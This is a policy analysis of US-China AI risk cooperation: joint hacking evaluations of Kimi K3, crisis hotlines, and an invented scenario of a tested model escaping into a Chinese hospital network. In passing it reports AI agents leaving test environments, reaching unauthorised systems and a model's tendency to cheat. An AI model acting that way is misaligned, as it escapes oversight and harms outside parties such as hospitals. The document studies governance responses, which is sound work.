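| **Exchange of methods:** showing each other how to test | How the rival defines and measures danger | Test questions, and tricks for getting the most out of a model | That the rival won't use the methods to build more dangerous models |
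| **Parallel testing:** running agreed tests at home and comparing results | How the rival's models score, perhaps including unreleased ones | Its own models' scores | That the rival reports its results honestly |
| **Early access:** letting the other side test a model before release | What is coming, while there is still time to fix it | An unreleased model, and how far ahead or behind its developer is | That the testers won't copy the model, leak it or rush to match it |
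| **Inspection:** visiting laboratories and data centres | Whether the rival's statements about training and testing are true | Equipment, security and research methods | That the inspectors won't spy |

Inspection and parallel testing require different kinds and amounts of trust. Inspection depends less on the rival's honesty, because inspectors can check the rival's claims, but it depends much more on the inspectors' good behaviour.

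The United States and China also have unequal access to each other's models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their weights, so American testers can run Chinese models on their own machines as often as they like. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and don't offer their services in China, so Chinese testers can learn much less without help. Washington already has much of the access that Beijing would have to negotiate for. But outside testing can't warn Washington about an open-weight model before its weights are published, which is the only time a bad result could still stop the release.

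### The test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and four days before it published the weights, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. Nothing in the published results suggests that Moonshot took part, so from Beijing's point of view this was outside testing by two allied countries. According to Just Security, K3 was the first Chinese model to get a separate assessment from the British institute, whose published work had covered only American systems until that year.

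One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software Chrome uses to run code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the software up to making the target run any code the attacker chooses.

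The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works alone. It can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The table also includes the exact ExploitBench scores from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

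| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 never got full control of a target in ExploitBench, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones. Four closed models had already done this, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

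Because ten attempts is a small sample, a model that succeeds once could have a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. If K3's true rate is 10 percent, an attacker who ran it 22 times would have a 90 percent chance of at least one success. With a model that succeeds 70 percent of the time, the attacker would need only two attempts to reach that chance. An attacker using the weaker model therefore needs more computing time, which may not be much of an obstacle if nobody notices the failures.

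The assessment also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers had switched off their outer safeguards, which are on in the versions sold to the public. They were therefore comparing K3 in a form anyone could use with American models in a form hardly anyone could use. That is a fair way to measure skill, but it probably overstates how much more help a criminal could have got from an American model that week.

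UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and listed several limits. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route open. UK AISI planned to run its fuller set of tests on K3 once the weights were public. The assessment also covered only hacking, so it did not reveal K3's tendency to cheat, which became known when the model left another test environment that summer.

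### One result, two readings

The South China Morning Post's headline put K3 "well behind" its American rivals, and Shen wrote that the result challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI. The trade publication TechInformed covered the same test under a headline that was also accurate, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Officials and politicians can be just as selective. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in 2025 that CAISI's report on DeepSeek was "clear that American AI dominates". Ro Khanna's August 2026 letter for the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP quoted the finding on safeguards but left out K3's scores.

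Khanna treated K3 as a Chinese hazard. A shared-hazard reading would start from different facts in the same assessment. At least five models could by then attack a weakly defended network without human help, and anyone would soon be able to download one of them. Hospitals and small firms in China also have weakly defended networks, so they could be attacked too.

The testers presented their results in a way that made them easier to read as a contest between countries. They plotted the best American and Chinese models against each other over time, and UK AISI summed up the work on its website by noting that K3 trailed the leading American models. Testers who wanted both governments to use a result could report whether a model had passed a threshold, such as completing the attack, and whether its safeguards held, without ranking countries. Ministers could still boast about the results, but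 they would have less evidence of a national lead to cite.

### A testing body without a permanent head

CAISI, the American half of the partnership, had lost two leaders in the months before the K3 assessment appeared. In April, the administration removed its new leader, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. According to Khanna's letter, it is widely believed that the reason was hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* two days before the assessment came out. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director.

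By autumn CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the centre as a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

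Publishing results seems to have been a bigger problem than testing. In the Just Security article, a former State Department official recalls seeing CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. Khanna asked Lutnick about reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments and had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released a voluntary framework for testing advanced models that it finished in August.

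All this limits how far up the ladder the United States can go. An American negotiator can hardly ask Beijing to follow testing rules that Washington keeps secret. Parallel testing requires each side to have a testing body whose results the other believes, and Chinese officials would have reason to doubt results from testers who answer to the White House. But a testing body close to the president might find it easier to make promises that the rest of the government keeps. Money is a smaller problem, since Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing operation, including regular tests of Chinese models.

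### Joint tests among friendly governments

Governments have much more experience testing models with friendly countries than with rivals. In December 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. They had tested the model before its release, which counts as early access in the sense used here. A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began work in November 2024, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

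The network has run three joint exercises, the first in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes the second, from February 2025, which looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, dealt with agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the exercise's subjects. Three members, including the European Union's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025). The exercises were meant more to improve the tests than to find out which models were dangerous, so they fall somewhere between an exchange of methods and parallel testing.

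No Chinese body belongs to the network. Its ten members, as listed by UK AISI (2026), are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The named participants in the second and third exercises also don't include a Chinese body or, more surprisingly, the United States. In early 2025 China set up a rough counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which could be a partner.

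Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to want China in the network. In February 2026, CAISI (2026) promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Just Security proposes that close partners make joint assessments routine and bring in other governments, including India, Israel and Taiwan. Beijing would then find it harder to dismiss any restrictions on Chinese models as American protectionism. The proposal would probably produce better tests, but Beijing is unlikely to join a body that includes Taiwan and gathers evidence for restricting Chinese companies.

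Chinese testers can still use some of the network's work because its guidance is online for anyone to read. Members continued drafting best practices for testing at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

### What rivals can share

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing is among the Chinese experts who want more than this. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. The difficulty is finding work that both governments could do together without regretting it.

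Bucknall and colleagues propose four questions to ask about any joint project. Would it advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere? Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead? Would it expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid? Would it give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software? They apply these questions to four areas of safety research.

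| Area | What the rivals would do | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check a claim about a model or a data centre | Visitors may learn about equipment and security, and a rival could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Write common rules for managing risks, reporting incidents and protecting weights | A government may try to bend the rules in favour of its own companies |
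| Infrastructure | Share computers or software for safety research | A partner may use them to build more capable models, or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Share test methods or test models together | Sharing may reveal how to get more out of a model, or secrets about weapons and hacking |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Verification is easier because it only confirms or refutes something a developer has already stated. Finding out what data a model was trained on could reveal a great deal, but checking a claim that it was trained on a particular dataset reveals only whether the claim is true. Protocols are easier because they record what both sides already know, so neither side gives away much. The researchers suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident, or with standards for protecting weights against theft that don't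 reveal how any one company protects its own.

Joint evaluations are less suitable for cooperation, but the risk depends on what they test. Comparing how often models give false or biased answers reveals little sensitive information, while comparing how well they can attack a power grid could reveal where the grid is weak. Bucknall and colleagues do not want governments to rule out joint evaluations.

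Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking compares the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. This is an important gap, because an area can be safe to share simply because little depends on it. For example, two governments might agree on how to define an incident without getting any better at preventing one. Verification could do a lot of good but is far from ready. Bucknall and colleagues call methods for checking how much computing power a developer has used "nascent", and they describe mathematical proofs of safety as badly underdeveloped for language models. Joint research on verification may be safe now, but a treaty that depended on the results would have to wait.

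Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 policy and company documents from the United States and China. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, with strong overlap on the need to tell users how a system works. System reliability, which testers can measure, was another shared concern. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the main American sources was President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The study therefore can't show how much the two countries' concerns still overlap.

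People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial expert talks to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats ranked near the top when Kimmel combined feasibility with importance. The survey isn't conclusive, since it covered only thirteen people from one former diplomat's circle, but seven of them had attended such talks.

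Tests for these threats can involve secrets, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. Testers need to know how to make a pathogen to judge whether a model's instructions for making it would work, but they need much less knowledge to judge whether the model refused. The two governments could therefore agree on a set of forbidden requests, count how often each country's models refuse, and leave each side to study the dangerous answers at home.

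### Revealed abilities, borrowed methods and hidden results

Critics of joint evaluation have a good case on at least three points. The most basic is that testing a model's dangers also reveals its abilities, and the models of racing discussed earlier suggest that rivals who learn they are nearly level may take more risks. Counting refusals avoids some of this problem, but a refusal matters only if the model could have done what the user asked, because a model that can't carry out a dangerous request is harmless even if it agrees to it.

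Governments could agree in advance on how much a test may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory from the air, but only with sensors whose resolution they had all agreed on. The host could inspect the aircraft first. An AI test could similarly report only whether a model had passed or failed a fixed standard. A government would then learn that its rival had a dangerous model without learning how far ahead the rival was, although a failing result would still give some indication.

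The next objection is that knowing how to test AI helps people build it. Testers want to see the most a model can do, so they look for ways to improve its performance. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and that developers have since built the instruction into some products. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives developers a score to aim at. For hacking, however, some of this knowledge is already available, because ExploitBench is public and any developer can practise on it. The objection is much stronger for biological weapons, where governments have good reasons to keep their tests secret. The objection would justify some care over Treasury Secretary Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices with China, but not dropping it.

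In parallel testing, a developer could also hide results by testing a weaker version of its model, reporting only its best run or leaving out a whole test. With an open-weight model, the other side can rerun the tests after release and compare the results. It cannot do this with a closed model, so Beijing would have to rely on OpenAI's reported results much more than Washington would have to rely on Moonshot's.

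Even a rerun may prove little if the test is small. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 32 percent of 41 pass-or-fail problems. If that is the model's true rate, an honest rerun could easily score from 18 to 46 percent by chance. A government that got 45 percent could suspect the developer of hiding something but could not show it. With 1,000 problems, the range would shrink to 29 to 35 percent. Rivals that want to check each other's results need much larger tests than allies do.

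### Nuclear locks and a nuclear test

The best-known case of a country helping its rival with safety is when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) for this case. The United States shared only basic designs, and neither country had to show the other the inside of a warhead.

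That makes the precedent narrower than people sometimes suggest. The United States shared knowledge without any joint testing, and it did not learn whether Soviet weapons were safe. Sharing also worked because the early devices were simple. Engineers built later versions deep into the weapon, so explaining them could reveal much more. In the 1990s the Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China, partly because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.

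For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a safeguard that one country can describe without handing over a model, such as a better way to keep agents inside a test environment. American companies learned much about this from their accidents in 2026. Telling Chinese developers what had gone wrong would make Americans a little safer even if China shared nothing in return, because fewer Chinese agents would escape onto the internet. It would also help China run riskier experiments with more confidence, but that drawback is probably small.

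The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a closer precedent for joint evaluation. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the two countries disagreed over how to measure the size of an explosion. In August 1988, Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American test with their own instruments. The next month, American scientists did the same at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The two governments then agreed on rules for checking compliance with the limit, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

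This was the highest level of inspection, between countries with thousands of warheads aimed at each other. But it came 14 years after the treaty was signed, and the scientists had to measure only the size of an explosion, which showed whether a country had kept to the limit and revealed fairly little about the bomb's design. AI has no equivalent measurement. The computing power used to train a model is perhaps the closest, since inspectors might one day be able to check it without seeing the model itself, but they could not have learned from it that Kimi K3 cheats.

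## Crisis hotlines and incident alerts

Even good tests miss things, so governments also need a way to talk once something has gone wrong. An incident channel lets one government tell another within minutes that an alarming event was an accident, though the message doesn't prove that the sender is telling the truth. In the earlier sum, the channel leaves the chance of an accident unchanged but can reduce the harm, mainly by making the victim less likely to retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered.

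Retaliating for an AI accident mistaken for an attack could do far more harm than the accident itself. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, reported that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to judge the other government's role. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, adds that the 2022 US nuclear policy seems to allow a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, published a similar warning that mistrustful powers could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation.

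### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full, because American diplomats in Moscow had to translate it, encode it and send it in pieces. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages by telegraph. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, writes that the ambassador remembered handing them to a messenger and praying that he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl.

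The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened at the end of August. It connected teleprinters rather than telephones. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which gave leaders a written record and some time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour, so both governments knew that the machines worked and were staffed.

The line was most useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier towards the ship and told Moscow over the line that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers who saw American warplanes flying towards the war zone would have had to guess why. But two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten military action unless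 Israel stopped fighting.

After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to protest. His message reached the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev quickly but did not settle the dispute. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter publicly called false.

The 1963 agreement did not define what either side had to report. A 1971 agreement filled part of the gap by requiring each government to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange arms-control notices around the clock. Al-Sayed thinks the centres' short, fixed message formats would be useful for AI because officials would have to settle many technical and organisational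 questions before they could fill them in.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The lines between the United States and China are newer and have a worse record. The two governments set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and a telephone link between their armed forces in 2008.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official by telephone. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart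 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The Chinese ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

Ruhl writes that Beijing has a history of ignoring such channels in a crisis. He thinks the United States and China lack the habit of crisis communication that Washington and Moscow learned from the Cuban missile crisis. China specialists often add that officials in Beijing can't safely say anything until the leadership has agreed on a position, so the first hours of a crisis are the worst time to call. Many Chinese officials also suspect that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to send more ships and planes close to their coast by making it less risky. Refusing a call can also be a way to show anger.

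The military link did help at least once, according to reports that Ruhl cites. In late 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. China took that call because it feared an attack, but it ignored calls when it was angry or embarrassed. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Beijing might well listen to an American explanation of a strange intrusion into a Chinese network. They give less reason to expect that Beijing would make the call if the model were Chinese.

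Regular meetings may help build the missing habit. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* models such a dialogue on the maritime safety talks that the two countries' armed forces have held since 1998. It argues that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides. But an unrelated dispute can still interrupt useful talks. China broke off the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

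### The rule that followed Chernobyl

A hotline lets a government report an accident but does not oblige it to. The clearest example of an obligation comes from nuclear power. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and Moscow did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

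By the end of September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A state must report an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and threaten safety in another country. It must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, when and where the accident happened and what kind it was. It must then send whatever information would help them limit the harm.

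The duty also covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction. The United States and China both joined the convention in the 1980s, so each has already accepted that it must report a company's nuclear accident to a rival. This is some evidence that great powers might accept a similar rule for AI.

The convention has no penalties, though, and the state that had the accident judges whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a radioactive form of the metal ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia, a party to the convention, denied having an accident. An AI agent that moves through rented computers in several countries may be much harder to trace than the ruthenium was, so a similar rule for AI would depend more on the honesty of the state reporting the accident.

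### From a proposal in 2024 to an agreement in 2026

Ruhl proposed an AI hotline in June 2024, a few weeks after American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI. It could be a new line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones, and it would cover military and civilian systems. In one of his examples, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants Beijing to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In another, China learns that a company in a third country has lost control of an advanced model, which is making money on the stock markets and trying to get into power or water systems.

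He also suggested an agreement like the one of 1971, under which each government might tell the other about large training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. That is a much bigger request, because a warning about a runaway drone reveals one failure, while notice of every large training run would show a rival how the race is going. In some of the models discussed earlier, that knowledge can make rivals more reckless. The hotline would probably be easier to agree on by itself.

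Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls, the subject most likely to have made them fail. Trump and Xi agreed to the alert channel at their summit in Washington later that week. The two governments then published separate descriptions of it, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

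| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Hotline | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

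Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but that the Chinese statement did not say this. The difference may be harmless branding, but it could matter if an American official decided that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" while Beijing thought Washington had promised to report it.

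Neither statement obliges anyone to send an alert. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides had also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Neither government has said which line it would use for an accident with a military AI system.

### What the two governments had not settled

On 10 November, a week before the next summit, Bessent again described the channel as a direct way to warn of serious incidents, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November, found that the public record lacked basic details: who would staff the channel, which incidents either side had to report, and what should happen after an alert.

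Whether the channel lasts could depend on who staffs it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that a senior National Security Council official and an acting special envoy led the American side of the 2024 talks. That channel ended when the president changed, mainly because of who had staffed it. If the new one depends on a few White House advisers, it could end the same way in January 2029. An office with permanent staff would be safer, but the American testing centre, an obvious candidate, still had no permanent head in November.

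The threshold for an alert is harder to choose. If it is too high, a government can find a reason to stay silent, and if it is too low, important warnings will get lost among trivial ones. A rule that covered every unsanctioned action against outsiders would have produced 19 alerts from the British institute's hacking test alone.

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical fault for an attack. He pointed to the contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example of crisis communication. Those governments had no written threshold for using their hotline in 1963 either, and it still proved useful in 1967. But they mostly feared nuclear war, and both could recognise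 a nuclear explosion. AI incidents range from a model looking up test answers to one that shuts down a hospital, so LaRoche's criticism applies more strongly to AI than it would have to the original hotline.

Chinese experts have asked for much the same things. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel needs named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He also thinks the two governments can build it without trusting each other first, as long as both admit they are vulnerable. Meanwhile, they could start with the limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested.

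*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and accidental cross-border effects. Officials would keep it working through routine exchanges and use other means to handle hostile state acts. That division would be hard to apply in the first hours of an intrusion, when the victim often can't tell whether a state is responsible. Officials would therefore have to accept questions through the channel about events that later turn out to be attacks.

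### A model in a hospital network

The following scenario is invented, though parts of it have already happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI model under internal testing got into non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Suppose an American company is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. Its engineers believe the test environment is sealed, but a configuration error has left it connected to the internet. The model looks for more computing power to solve a problem and finds a poorly protected server at a hospital in Chengdu. It steals a password and starts moving through the hospital's network.

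| Hours after the break-in | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The company sees a long test that is still running. The government knows nothing. | Hospital staff notice an unfamiliar account and a slow server. |
| 2 to 6 | A monitoring system raises an alarm. The engineer on duty assumes that the hospital is part of the simulation. | The hospital disconnects its records, postpones operations and reports the intrusion. |
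| 6 to 12 | The company realises that the hospital is real, stops the test and calls its lawyers. | Investigators see a fast, skilled intruder using rented computers in Singapore, and then find American addresses behind them. |
| 12 to 24 | The company tells a federal agency, whose officials debate whether to alert Beijing. | Security officials ask whether other hospitals are next, and whether to retaliate. |

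From about the sixth hour, somebody in the United States knows that nobody ordered the intrusion, which is what officials in Beijing most need to know. The channel is useful only if the company tells the American government, and the government tells Beijing, before Chinese officials act on a wrong guess.

The table also gives an optimistic picture of the company. In July, OpenAI did not connect its models to the Hugging Face intrusion until four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Al-Sayed considers the main weakness of the nuclear centres as a model to be that they carry notices about a government's own weapons, which the government understands, while private companies hold the facts about AI incidents. She notes that American rules are light and that some of the 2026 intrusions became known only because companies reported themselves. She calls such a channel pointless unless states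 also regulate the companies. That goes a little too far, since a voluntary report can still prevent a mistake, but it will often arrive too late. Even a legally required report may be too slow. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The convention on nuclear accidents lists the facts that a state should send, and most have a fairly close equivalent for AI.

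| Nuclear accident | Model in the hospital network |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the model left its test, and the internet addresses it used |
| Facility or activity involved | A hacking test by a private company, with no government involvement |
| Likely cause and how the accident may develop | The configuration error, what the model was trying to do, and whether any copies are still running |
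| What the release contains | Passwords it took, files it opened or changed, and programs it left behind |
| Measures to protect people | What the company has shut down, and what the hospital should disconnect, reset or check |

The alert could leave out the model's weights, its test scores and the way the company trained it. The hospital does not need them.

#### Why the sender might stay silent

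The company's lawyers may advise it to admit nothing, because the hospital could sue and a prosecutor might treat the intrusion as a crime. Its managers may want to hide that an unreleased model exists, or how easily it broke in. Officials in Washington would also have reasons to wait, since an alert would give Beijing a signed statement that American AI had attacked a hospital, which state media could publish the same day. If the Chinese hadn't yet noticed the intrusion, the alert would create a scandal that might otherwise be avoided.

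Some of these problems have partial solutions. The governments could agree that an alert is not an admission of legal liability, and that the receiver will keep it confidential for a few days. The nuclear convention already lets a state mark information as confidential. American law could also protect a company that reports quickly from some penalties, but not all, because full protection would let companies escape blame for careless testing just by reporting it.

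The risk of staying silent also depends on what the other side is likely to discover by itself. A government that expects investigators to trace the model back to California within a week has good reason to speak first.

#### Why the receiver might doubt the message

A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also have reason to call it an accident. Chinese officials would remember that American intelligence agencies break into foreign networks, and might wonder whether the "test" was a cover story. They might also suspect that Washington was trying to learn how much of the intrusion they had detected. An American official would be just as wary of an alert from Beijing. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with their government's knowledge, according to Lim and Kok. China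 called the accusation groundless.

An alert should reassure the receiver more when an honest sender is likely to send one and an attacker is unlikely to fake one. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an attack and an accident are equally likely, and an attacker would send a false alert 10 percent of the time. The numbers in the table are invented, and its two columns differ in how quickly American companies report accidents to their government.

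| | Companies report slowly | Companies report at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alert on the first day, if it was an accident | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of an alert on the first day, if it was an attack | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it was an attack, if an alert arrives | 25% | 10% |
| Chance that it was an attack, if no alert arrives | 56% | 90% |

Prompt reporting makes alerts more reassuring, but it can also lead to a false alarm when no alert comes. If Beijing comes to expect a warning within hours and an American company fails to notice its own accident, Chinese officials might conclude that they are under attack. So the governments would need to let the affected country ask about an incident before it receives an alert, and to treat "we don't know yet, and we are checking" as a normal reply.

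A sender can make an alert more believable by including information that an attacker would not want to give away. If Washington sends the list of stolen passwords and the addresses of every computer the model used, the hospital can lock the intruder out within minutes. An intelligence service that wanted to stay in the network would lose its access by sending this information. This is the kind of costly signal Kydd described, and Chinese technicians can check the information without trusting anyone. A spy might still give up one way in to protect another.

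The channel works much less well for open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country downloaded Kimi K3 and used it against a hospital in Ohio, Moonshot would have no record of the attack, so Beijing could not send a warning. The two governments could still use the line to say they were not responsible and to share their investigators' findings.

### Whether Hugging Face would have qualified

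The Hugging Face incident began and ended with American companies, so a rule that covered only harm to the other country would not have required Washington to tell Beijing. The incident might also have fallen outside Bessent's first description of the system, which Lim and Kok say covered AI incidents that could threaten national security. His November description, a serious incident involving one side's own models, would clearly cover it. So would a rule based on loss of control, since the agents attacked computers their developer never meant them to touch.

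A rule modelled on the nuclear convention would apply to accidents that had crossed a border or might do so. It would probably cover the incident too, because nobody knew at first how far the agents had gone.

An alert would still have come late. Until OpenAI recognised its own models, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing, which could already read about it in the news. After that, an alert could have given Chinese companies the addresses and methods the agents had used, so they could search their own records. Chinese developers who publish models on Hugging Face would also have wanted to know quickly whether the agents had altered any files there. Only engineers at OpenAI and Hugging Face could have told them, and no official in Washington or Beijing had the power to make those engineers answer within the hour.

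## Controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities

A hotline is little help when a criminal attacks a hospital with a downloaded model, because no company or government controls that copy. Governments can prevent such attacks only by acting before the criminal gets a capable enough model. Proliferation controls are meant to do this, but people often confuse them with export controls and bans aimed at the rival country.

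Some controls keep dangerous capabilities from third parties, with both rivals acting as suppliers. If American and Chinese companies both refuse to help strangers build biological weapons, both countries are safer, so each wants the other's refusals to work. Other controls deny capabilities to the rival itself. American limits on selling advanced chips to China are an example, and Beijing has a strong incentive to get around them. In terms of the earlier sum, controls on third parties reduce non-state misuse for both countries, while controls aimed at the rival reduce the harm that B's government can do to A, at B's expense.

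Officials can describe either policy as keeping dangerous technology away from bad people. A useful test is whether the government proposing a rule would accept it for its own companies.

### What governments could control

| | Use against third parties | Use against the rival | Can the other side check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | Both gain if developers guard weights from thieves and don't publish the most dangerous ones | Each wants to keep its best weights from the other's spies | Everyone can see when a developer publishes weights, but protection against theft is hard to judge without a visit |
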